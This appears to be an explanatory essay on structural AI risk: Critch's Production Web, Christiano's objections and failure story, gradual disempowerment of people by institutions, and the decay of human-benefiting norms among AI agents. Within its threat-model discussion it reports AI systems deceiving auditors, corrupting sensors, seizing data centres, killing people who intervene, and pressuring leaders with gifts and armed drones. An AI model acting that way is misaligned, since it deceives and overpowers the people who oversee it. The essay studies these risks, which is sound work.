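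Critch's flash-war story applies the idea to deterrence. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each country threatens to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, officials watch the systems' output under public orders to retaliate. In both versions one system malfunctions, and the shared rule of deterring major threats with major threats turns the malfunction into a war that kills everyone. More reliable detection would reduce the danger, and so would less distrust between the countries.

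### Forerunners

Critch credits several earlier writers. The closest to his idea is the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers drive children to soccer practice. Algorithms and robots then replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each replacement makes business sense, but in the end the company serves no human purpose.

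A steel company that wants only mining robots and a robot company that wants only steel could trade forever without human customers, but Alexander also saw why such a loop would be hard to start. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. People would also remain the ultimate shareholders. He concluded that such a loop could arise only by accident, perhaps because a hundred layers of companies each slightly misjudged what the layer below wanted.

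The other main forerunner is the idea of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that people usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. A structural risk comes from the incentives and surroundings that a technology creates, and changing one person's behaviour would do little to reduce it. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

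Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On a well-known but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread the war even though the trains ran as intended. Structure can also contribute to what looks like an accident. An Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared that a jerky ride would compare badly with competitors' cars.

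*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) treats one sense of "structural risk" as essentially the same idea as Critch's. Critch adds the control loop, which gives a reason why the conditions that create the risk persist.

### Where does an aligned company turn on its shareholders?

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI systems on human feedback, raised Alexander's difficulty again in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why any company would aim at production if its AI systems did what its shareholders wanted. An aligned company could also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them, then hand the proceeds to its shareholders. Competition explains why companies produce a great deal, but not why their owners get nothing out of it.

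Christiano asked for a concrete decision in which such a company acts against its shareholders. He argued that if oxygen were running short, an aligned AI chief executive should work as hard to secure oxygen for people as electricity for factories. It should also explain the danger to the board, because the outcome would be a disaster by its own standards too.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls compound. If each of a million decisions in a row preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, almost nothing would be left at the end. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board members regularly to check that it is doing what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every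 board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree to stop, and antitrust law may hinder such an agreement.

Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants. The two disagreed partly about what "misalignment" means, but also about how much it costs a company to keep looking after people.

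Christiano thought owners would lose very little by spending some of their income on human purposes. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on these purposes. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the share falls by less than a third, which strengthens his case. The table applies the same calculation to companies that grow more slowly for any reason.

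| Growth rate compared with the average | Growth while the economy grows 10,000-fold | Starting share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,000-fold | 40% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |
| 10% | 2.5-fold | 0.03% |

Spending money on people puts a company near the top of the table, but waiting for people to approve each deal could put it near the bottom if its rivals deal many times faster. Critch's argument therefore depends on whether owners can stay in control without slowing the company down. An AI system that understood its owners well could act at full speed and consult them only on large questions, which would put the company at only a small disadvantage. If the system needed constant supervision to act as its owners wanted, the disadvantage would be ruinous, and the underlying problem would be poor alignment after all.

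Christiano's objection is more reassuring for shareholders than for everyone else. Even if a company serves its owners perfectly, people who own no shares can still end up with no wages and no bargaining power. They would depend on taxes, which Christiano mentions, and therefore on governments remaining accountable to them. A broader argument about states and culture casts doubt on whether governments would remain accountable.

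Carl Shulman, another commenter, argued that governments would at least prevent the worst. The United States and its allies, together with China, control most of the world economy, so few parties would need to agree. Their AI advisers, if honest, would tell leaders that the current course would kill them along with everyone else. Critch was less confident, and put the chance that a race between cultures to give up control would end in extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single agency.

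### Christiano's own story

Later in April 2021, Christiano published a story that he described as similar in many ways. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), AI systems also take over factories, investment and weapons design, until people can judge their decisions only by results. Some early results turn out to be false. One financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.

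People respond sensibly by adding cameras, checking the auditors and penalising any system whose deception is discovered later. This works for years. But the systems have learned to make things look good by every available measure, and the measures come to depend on machines that nobody understands. Eventually AI systems corrupt the sensors, seize data centres, replace the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

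Christiano said explicitly that each machine in his story is misaligned, because each looks for plans that people will later judge to be good. None of them is trying to help people but failing because of how it interacts with others.

Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for a newsletter on alignment research, found them very similar and thought they plausibly described one kind of failure. He said Critch's story emphasises humanity's failure to coordinate, while Christiano's emphasises the failure of intent alignment. He thought the stories would become implausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe, and Critch agreed. Shah leaned towards alignment as the better target for technical research, but thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than the difference between the two targets.

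That seems right about the stories as written. The objectives of Critch's companies are "large and opaque networks of parameters" tuned to produce productive business practices, and nothing in that description ties them to the shareholders' wishes. His story depends on misaligned companies, competition strong enough to make owners accept them, and governments that fail to agree on limits. Christiano's depends on an alignment problem that stays unsolved despite great effort, and on competition that makes people use the systems anyway. Neither story shows that AI systems that served their owners would destroy those owners merely by trading with each other.

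The agreement between Critch and Shah is still compatible with structural remedies. If alignment turns out to be hard, slower competition would give people time to notice and correct failures. Christiano thought his story would be much less frightening if AI progress were much slower.

### Force and manipulation

Some versions of the Production Web contain a good deal of hostile conduct, although it appears in discussions of AI risk as a catastrophe that nobody intends. In the DAO version, which has the most, programs run anonymous news sites and leak true information to weaken companies' bargaining positions. They give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Armed drones visit national leaders to encourage them to give up nuclear weapons. These programs take power from people in order to keep producing, so this version belongs with takeover scenarios, although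 no single system takes over. Christiano's story also ends in a takeover.

The first three versions are harder to classify. No machine attacks anyone, but the factories are "well-defended", and Critch doesn't explain who decided to defend them or against whom. The word "appease" raises a similar doubt, because it could mean that the companies have a strategy towards people, supplying cheap goods only until they no longer need people's consent, rather than just selling to whoever pays.

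Critch and Russell supply much of the material for a version of this story without hostility. They compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. A society that got all its food from automated companies could switch them off, but doing so would cause a famine. The companies wouldn't need to defend themselves. They would outbid people for land and water, and governments would hesitate to stop them. This version fits the norm-based path best, but it leaves open Christiano's question about where the owners' money goes.

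### People who accept being replaced

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) estimates about an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He attributes 35 percentage points of that to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any work people can. He attributes the other 50 to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which industries automate until they sustain an economy without people. He expects this to become inevitable most likely between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

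Critch explained in the comments that any loss of control counts towards the 35 points, even if automated industry then causes the deaths. The 50 points therefore cover only scenarios where people keep control of the first AGI systems but still die out.

In those worlds, Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism, and to gain economic power as that replacement proceeds. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. The AI systems could then be perfectly obedient to owners who don't mind if humanity ends. The Production Web story doesn't rely on successionists, though Critch had raised a version of the idea in his 2021 replies to Christiano, where he described people who don't care whether humanity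 survives gaining power through AI that is aligned with them.

This answers Christiano's objection, but the catastrophe now depends on people who knowingly accept it, so it is no longer one that nobody wants. The argument also has to explain how a small minority prevails. One commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, so the main obstacle would be agreeing that extinction was coming and on what would prevent it. The 50% is a personal forecast, and Critch doesn't derive it from a model of how that minority's wealth would grow.

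As a remedy, he wants people to maintain industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. He founded a healthcare company partly for this reason, and has since explored whether AI agents could arrive at a shared morality by reasoning. A sceptic replied that machines can expand so quickly that any industry specific to humans would soon be too small to matter. If so, the law or the machines' owners would have to protect those industries, because commercial strength alone would not be enough.

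### Automated companies so far

Real companies offer little evidence yet, though the first stage of the story, management software, exists as a product. Ganglani (2026), a software developer, spent a weekend testing Paperclip, a free program that organises AI agents as a company with an organisation chart, goals and budgets. In *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, Ganglani concluded that a "zero-human" company still needs a human, but one person's weekend trial is weak evidence of what a determined business could do.

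A more ambitious test may follow. Gil (2026) reports that Skyfall AI, a start-up that first tried its system on the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, wants to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million. Its AI would run much of the company, including pricing, marketing and finance, while people gradually withdrew. As of July this was a plan. Even if it succeeded, the company would be far from a Production Web, because an online shop depends on human customers and on suppliers it doesn't control. A Production Web would need mines, power stations and building sites that can operate without either.

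Paperclip also has approval gates, where the agents must wait for a person's consent. They are a small version of the meetings Critch expects boards to abandon. If companies that remove such gates consistently take business from those that keep them, his control loop is operating. Christiano's estimate of the cost looks more accurate if companies can keep approval for the large decisions and lose almost nothing.

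## Institutions that stop needing people: gradual disempowerment

Christiano's objection to the Production Web left open whether governments would stay accountable to people who own no shares in automated companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments might not. Governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them, so people could lose much of their influence once AI systems can do that work. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does exactly what its operator asks.

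### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, and mean by it how far something satisfies what people want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned on purpose, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
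3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

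Some of this concerns familiar harms. For instance, a company that profits from addictive games could use AI to make them more addictive. The case for a catastrophe depends on a more original idea, that institutions behave well partly because they need people.

### Explicit and implicit control

Explicit control is deliberate action to steer an institution, such as voting or boycotting a company. Implicit control is the influence people have because the institution can't work without them. A president who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it. The soldiers may never refuse an order, but the possibility that they could limits which orders the president gives. An army of autonomous weapons would remove that limit without any change in the law.

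Explicit control often depends on implicit control. Workers go on strike deliberately, but a strike works only if the employer needs them. Boycotts depend on customers having money, which most of them earn by working.

Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit control is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen what happens without it. For the same reason, its importance is hard to test, and people have suffered under terrible governments despite it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even those governments relied on people, which left people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs.

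### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that today's economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. Most consumers can buy things only if someone pays them to work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

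Competition pushes companies in this direction, as in the Production Web. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll contributions when they hire people, but few comparable costs when they use AI. People may also stop learning skills before AI can do the work. A law firm that expects AI to take over research might hire fewer trainees now, leaving it with fewer experienced lawyers in ten years and a stronger reason to use AI.

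Healthy wages today may give little warning of what happens later. Two results show why, though neither is a forecast. In an illustration that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economic simulations, wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before it has taken over all of it. In a formal model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment can rise gradually as companies replace their staff bit by bit, then jump when companies without people become cheaper than companies with them.

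### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even grow richer, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

The step between them is competition for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. In an example with invented numbers, the amount of land never changes, and people and automated companies each spend a tenth of their income on it.

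| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People's income | 90 | 180 |
| Automated companies' income | 10 | 1,620 |
| People's share of all income | 90% | 10% |
| Price of land | 1 | 18 |
| Share of land people can afford | 90% | 10% |

People's income has doubled, so they can buy twice as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But their spending on land buys only a ninth as much as before. Even if they spent their entire income on land, they would get only about 53% of what they used before.

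The example treats people as buyers. If they already own the land, its rising price makes them rich, and they can refuse to sell. Better farming could also let them live on less of it. So relative disempowerment becomes absolute only if people have lost their ownership of a scarce resource, through sale, debt, taxes or a change in the law, and can't buy as much of it as they need. Kulveit and colleagues describe another route, in which machines become better customers than people and suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on. That also requires people's share of spending to become very small.

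Even a severe loss of influence need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence over civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, so dependence on AI doesn't meet this definition by itself. The claim that people could not recover therefore has to be argued separately, and Kulveit and colleagues base their argument mostly on culture and the state.

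### Culture that machines pass on

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and treat it as something that evolves. Recipes, religions and jokes exist in many variants, and those that people remember and repeat crowd out the rest. Some variants spread because they help people, as good farming methods do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses, as chain letters do. All of them have needed human minds to survive, which limited the damage, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

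This limit is the cultural form of implicit control, since it works even if nobody judges the belief correctly. The limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates. Ideas might then spread because those systems can easily understand or transmit them, or benefit from them. An idea could then harm the people who hold it without becoming rarer.

Suppose AI systems pass on two pieces of advice, a short general rule and a story full of local detail. Each time, the rule survives with 95% probability and the story with 80%. After ten rounds, about 60% of the copies of the rule remain but only 11% of the copies of the story. The rule has become more than five times as common as the story, whichever gives better advice. (The percentages are invented.)

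Two results described earlier are consistent with this account. People in mostly AI groups adopted the agents' way of describing a shape, and AI judges favoured AI-written product descriptions. But both results concern wording, and neither shows a harmful idea lasting longer than a helpful one.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality known as "Sydney". Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then make an unrelated model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues present this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent such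 behaviour, so explicit control has worked, at least for a pattern that everyone could recognise.

Faster cultural change is a separate danger, even if machines have no tastes of their own. AI could generate and test thousands of political slogans or conspiracy theories and keep those that people find hardest to resist. Societies have slowly learned to cope with spam and online radicalisation, but they would have less time to adapt to each new trick.

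People would have good reasons to let this happen. An AI companion is patient at any hour, and an AI tutor costs far less than a human one. AI would also become harder to avoid as more conversation passes through it, much as it is now hard to deal with a court without a lawyer.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, yet their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Under absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, or AI systems use them as a resource in cultural conflicts they can't follow.

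How far culture has moved in this direction depends on its audience. If only humans listen to a song written by AI, it still has to please them, so people still do the selecting. AI agents were still rare among the website visitors Packer counted, but that count understates their influence, because an assistant that summarises the news for a million people also selects what reaches them. Even so, most ideas still have to appeal to a person at some point, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how quickly that is changing.

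### The state

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in the military and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive and responsive. They also credit this need with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies, two generations after their authoritarian governments began investing in education.

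AI could weaken each of these ties. A government that taxes AI companies has less to gain from educated and productive citizens. Automated police and surveillance make it harder for officers to refuse orders and help the government stop protests before they grow. Officials and judges now use discretion when a rule produces an absurd result. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, the law might shift toward rules that other machines can process easily, as with the machine-only order format. Citizens would then need AI to find out what the law requires of them.

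The nearest real comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its people. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive substantial public benefits but have little say in government. These two countries are better examples of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a government can stop responding to its people when it no longer needs their money, but that strong institutions can prevent this. All these states still needed people as soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what would happen if a state stopped needing people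 altogether.

In the most extreme version, a state treats people as threats and deliberately removes them from decisions. If AI systems make that choice, they have hostile intent in the sense used here, and the scenario becomes a takeover. The milder versions require only that governments save money and compete with their neighbours.

### How losses in one system weaken the others

Healthy institutions can help correct failing ones, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same channels just as well. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and would have more money to spend on it as they succeeded.

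Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. If it then becomes less responsive to them, they have lost the economic power they might have used against it. Likewise, a state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may read.

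A small calculation shows why the connection between systems matters. Suppose people start with 90% of all income. Each year, automation takes 10 points from them, and the government returns 10 points multiplied by their political voice, which runs from 0 to 1. Their voice either stays at 0.9 or always equals their current share of income.

| Years | Share of income if voice stays fixed | Share of income if voice follows income |
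|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 84% |
| 10 | 80% | 74% |
| 20 | 70% | 33% |
| 24 | 66% | 2% |

After five years, the two cases look almost the same. By the time they clearly differ, people in the second case have much less political power to respond with.

The result depends on how strongly the government corrects the loss. If it returned 12 points instead of 10, multiplied by people's voice, people who started at 90% would gain income every year, while people who started at 80% would still lose it. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore holds only if the systems are connected and the forces that restore people's influence are weaker than those that reduce it.

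### Capital, votes, warnings and resistance

People who lose their wages could still live on income from property, as many retired people do. If they own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds, they receive the profits. Kulveit and colleagues counter this argument with Millidge's comparison to England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those landowners stayed rich, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

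Recent economic models suggest that ownership helps but has to be protected. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners of a country's automated businesses reinvest profits that the country does not tax, and their share of its capital climbs towards 70%. Taxing those profits and putting the money into a public investment fund slows the shift. The foreign owners are presumably people, so the model shows how one country could lose control of its economy, but not how humanity as a whole could.

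*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies whose workers are also customers. A company that automates saves on wages but shares the resulting loss of sales with its competitors, so each company automates more than would be best for them together. Giving workers a share of the profits reduces this excess automation, but eliminates it only if workers spend all of that income in the same industry. The model explains why companies might automate too much even when they can foresee the consequences, but it doesn't cover political influence.

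Votes are a different kind of protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry by noting that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Pensioners offer some evidence against this view, because they do little paid work but still vote, and many governments protect their pensions carefully. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and their governments still depend on those workers. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population that the state didn't need.

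AI assistants that serve their users well could also warn them about gradual disempowerment. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that this is exactly the sort of problem corrigibility would solve. An AI system is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it and helps them do so. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning individual systems is not enough, because institutions can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions.

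People haven't been permanently disempowered if they can still correct AI systems and change how institutions use them. But people who are warned can still have an incentive to ignore the warning, as the boards do in Critch's scenario. A shop owner whose rival is about to automate needs an agreement with that rival, and her assistant can help draft one but can't make the rival sign it.

States could impose such agreements, and citizens could demand them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He says the feedback loops they describe only make things worse, and they mostly leave out social movements, conflict and differences between countries. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters won rules on AI after a strike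 in 2023. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger labour protections, to follow a different path from the United States or China.

His criticism weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth and global, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Jedlička expects the approach of advanced AI to cause major social upheaval, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues would add that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. This kind of resistance also works best while people are still hard to replace, since screenwriters could strike because the studios needed them.

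### What researchers have measured

Researchers have looked at single conversations, at jobs and at the skills people need to supervise AI, but no study has measured humanity's influence over its institutions.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of them also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a chat what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for such distortion. Claude rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

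Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common form, in which the chatbot might, for example, confirm a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it.

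Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. A company that trains its assistants on ratings might therefore discourage them from giving unwelcome advice, including warnings. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged potentially disempowering responses. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users chose to rate, but the researchers couldn't determine why. More vulnerable users may have started leaving ratings.

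Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment across civilisation as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured. A person can get bad relationship advice, for example, and still keep a job, a vote and savings. The researchers propose that individual harms could be connected to gradual disempowerment because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If AI distorts the values those teams express, important work could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone.

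Evidence about jobs is more relevant to the argument. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how more than 20 mostly large companies, in industries such as healthcare, retail and manufacturing, experimented with generative AI. Where companies used it, workers shifted from doing tasks to supervising them. Customer service staff, for example, sometimes watched a bot talk to customers. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Because companies made very different choices with similar tools, they conclude that employers decide how AI affects work.

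That finding counts against the idea that technology dictates the result, at least for now. It doesn't show that companies will still be free to choose once competitors can run without supervisors. The study relies on interviews and meetings from the first years of adoption, and the companies in it still needed people. It describes how people's work changed, while gradual disempowerment concerns what happens when companies no longer need them.

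A supervisor also has to be able to notice mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who mostly approves an agent's actions gets less practice at the work, loses track of what the agent is doing and starts approving requests without reading them. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are most needed.

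Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training could favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, which would make careful review rarer still, even if nobody intended it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to break the loop, such as planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, and making them do some of the work unaided.

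Their paper states a position and reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence it cites is thin, including developers' accounts of their own boredom and a brain-activity study of people writing essays. Airline pilots and nuclear plant operators have supervised automated systems for decades, as Armstrong and Shah note, so good training and job design can preserve at least some skill. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

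Still, this work is most relevant to the difference between having formal control and being able to use it. A company can require a person's approval for every large payment and still have nobody who understands the payments. If the same happened in courts, ministries and central banks, people would keep their formal authority but find it hard to use. Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened on that scale.

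### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals begin with measurement. Governments could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how many major corporate decisions they make. Researchers could measure how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI. The complexity of new laws might show how well people can still understand them. Tracking several measures matters because the early change in any single one could be too small to notice, as the calculation about political voice suggests.

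Another set of proposals would limit AI's influence directly. Laws could require people to make certain decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human work. The more these measures cost, the more companies and countries gain by evading them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard them mostly as stopgaps that depend on international cooperation.

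*Position* proposes taxing AI and urges governments to act early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. This makes sense if people's political voice is going to weaken. But a government that relies on this tax for its income depends on AI, which is the rentier problem again. Paying the revenue into a citizen-owned fund, with legal rights the government can't easily revoke, would reduce that danger.

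Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence, for instance through faster and more representative democratic processes. They don't assume more democracy is always enough, because voters whose opinions are shaped by a manipulative culture could steer the state badly. They also call for longer-term research on "ecosystem alignment", which would study how a whole society of people and AI systems can keep serving people. So far, the term describes a problem more than a method for solving it.

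The most practical idea in "Gradual Disempowerment" may be AI delegates, which would argue for a person's interests and keep pace with other machines. A tenant's delegate could negotiate with a landlord's, and a citizen's could respond to every proposed regulation. But the delegates would deal mostly with each other, so they could settle on conventions that make negotiation easier for them and that the people they represent would not have chosen.

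## Why norms that benefit humans might die out

AI delegates that negotiate mostly with one another could start with a norm of protecting the people they represent. But protecting people takes time and money, and delegates that skip it might win more business. In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Brendan Kelters argues that norms like this will tend to disappear as AI spreads, a process he calls Systematic Alignment Decay.

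### Kinship, rewards and threats

Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* summarises the argument, which has roughly seven steps:

1. The behaviour of AI systems evolves. Norms that help the systems holding them to survive and spread become more common, and norms that hold them back become rarer.
2. A norm of benefiting another party for its own sake lasts only if the two are kin, or if the other party rewards those who follow the norm or threatens those who don't.
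3. AI systems and people are not kin.
4. Rewarding and threatening both take power over the shared environment.
5. People have less of that power as AI spreads.
6. Norms of benefiting people for their own sake will therefore tend to disappear from AI systems.
7. Powerful systems that have no such norms and little need for people are unlikely to maintain people's living standards.

A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread because the sister often carries the same gene. An AI system that helps a person doesn't help a copy of itself, so helping people can't spread this way. Rewards and threats can also make helpful behavior spread, as when a customer renews a subscription or a regulator imposes a fine, but only while customers have money and regulators have authority.

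None of the steps involves a hostile system or one smarter than people. Kelters also thinks the norms would decay even if everyone shared the costs and benefits of AI fairly.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that serving a person's interests lowers an agent's payoff by 2 per deal. In a share *h* of deals, a person can notice this and reward it, which adds 10 to the agent's payoff. On average, an agent that follows the norm gains 10*h* − 2 more per deal than one that ignores it, so it benefits from following the norm if *h* is above 0.2.

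The replicator equation, a standard tool in evolutionary game theory, turns payoffs like these into a forecast. It assumes that a type of agent becomes more common in proportion to how much better it does than the average agent. If *x* is the share of agents that follow the norm, then *x* changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(10*h* − 2)

The equation implies that the ratio of followers to other agents changes by a factor of exp(10*h* − 2) per unit of time. At *h* = 0.1, the ratio shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit. If 90% of agents follow the norm at the start, the ratio falls from 9 to 0.45 after three units, leaving about 31% of agents following the norm. The equation doesn't specify the length of a time unit, which depends on how quickly companies replace their agents.

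People's power to reward agents would probably decline gradually. In the next table, *h* starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.05 per time unit.

| Time | Deals in which a person can reward the agent | Agents following the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 96% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 5% | 72% |
| 6 | 0% | 31% |

At time 4, the norm is as common as it was at the start, although people have already lost two-thirds of their power to reward it. Kelters warns of this kind of delay. The effects appear only once behaviour has adjusted, so a society could pass the safe limit without noticing.

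The threshold of 0.2 is optimistic because it assumes that agents treat every deal alike. Suppose some agents can tell beforehand which deals a person can reward, and serve people only in those. They gain 8*h* per deal, which is more than the 10*h* − 2 gained by agents that serve people in every deal, whenever *h* is below 1. At *h* = 0.3, the selective agents gain 2.4 and the others gain 1. People are then well served only where they can check, because of the rewards, and the norm of serving them for their own sake still dies out.

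The second step of the argument concerns two parties, however, and agents can also enforce norms on one another. In the game with the auditor, if only one agent abandons the human-readable format, it loses its deals whatever the auditor does. If agents meet at random, that convention survives as long as more than 60% of them use it. A norm that benefits people can therefore survive after they lose the power to reward it, if breaking it makes an agent harder for others to deal with. Many norms that burden agents don't have this property. For example, an agent that neglects its user's interests may be just as easy to trade with.

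### Why alignment and laws might not stop it

Kelters thinks better methods of aligning individual systems would not solve the problem, because they don't change which systems spread. In the example with *h* at 0.1, starting with 99% of agents following the norm instead of 90% delays the decline by only 2.4 time units.

However, the equation predicts no decline if every agent follows the norm, because there is no other kind of agent to copy. Kelters's conclusion therefore depends on a supply of agents that ignore the norm. They could come from a careless developer, a user who writes ruthless instructions, or retraining that weakens the norm by accident. In a world with many developers, at least one of these seems very likely to happen, but a law that kept such agents rare would delay the decline.

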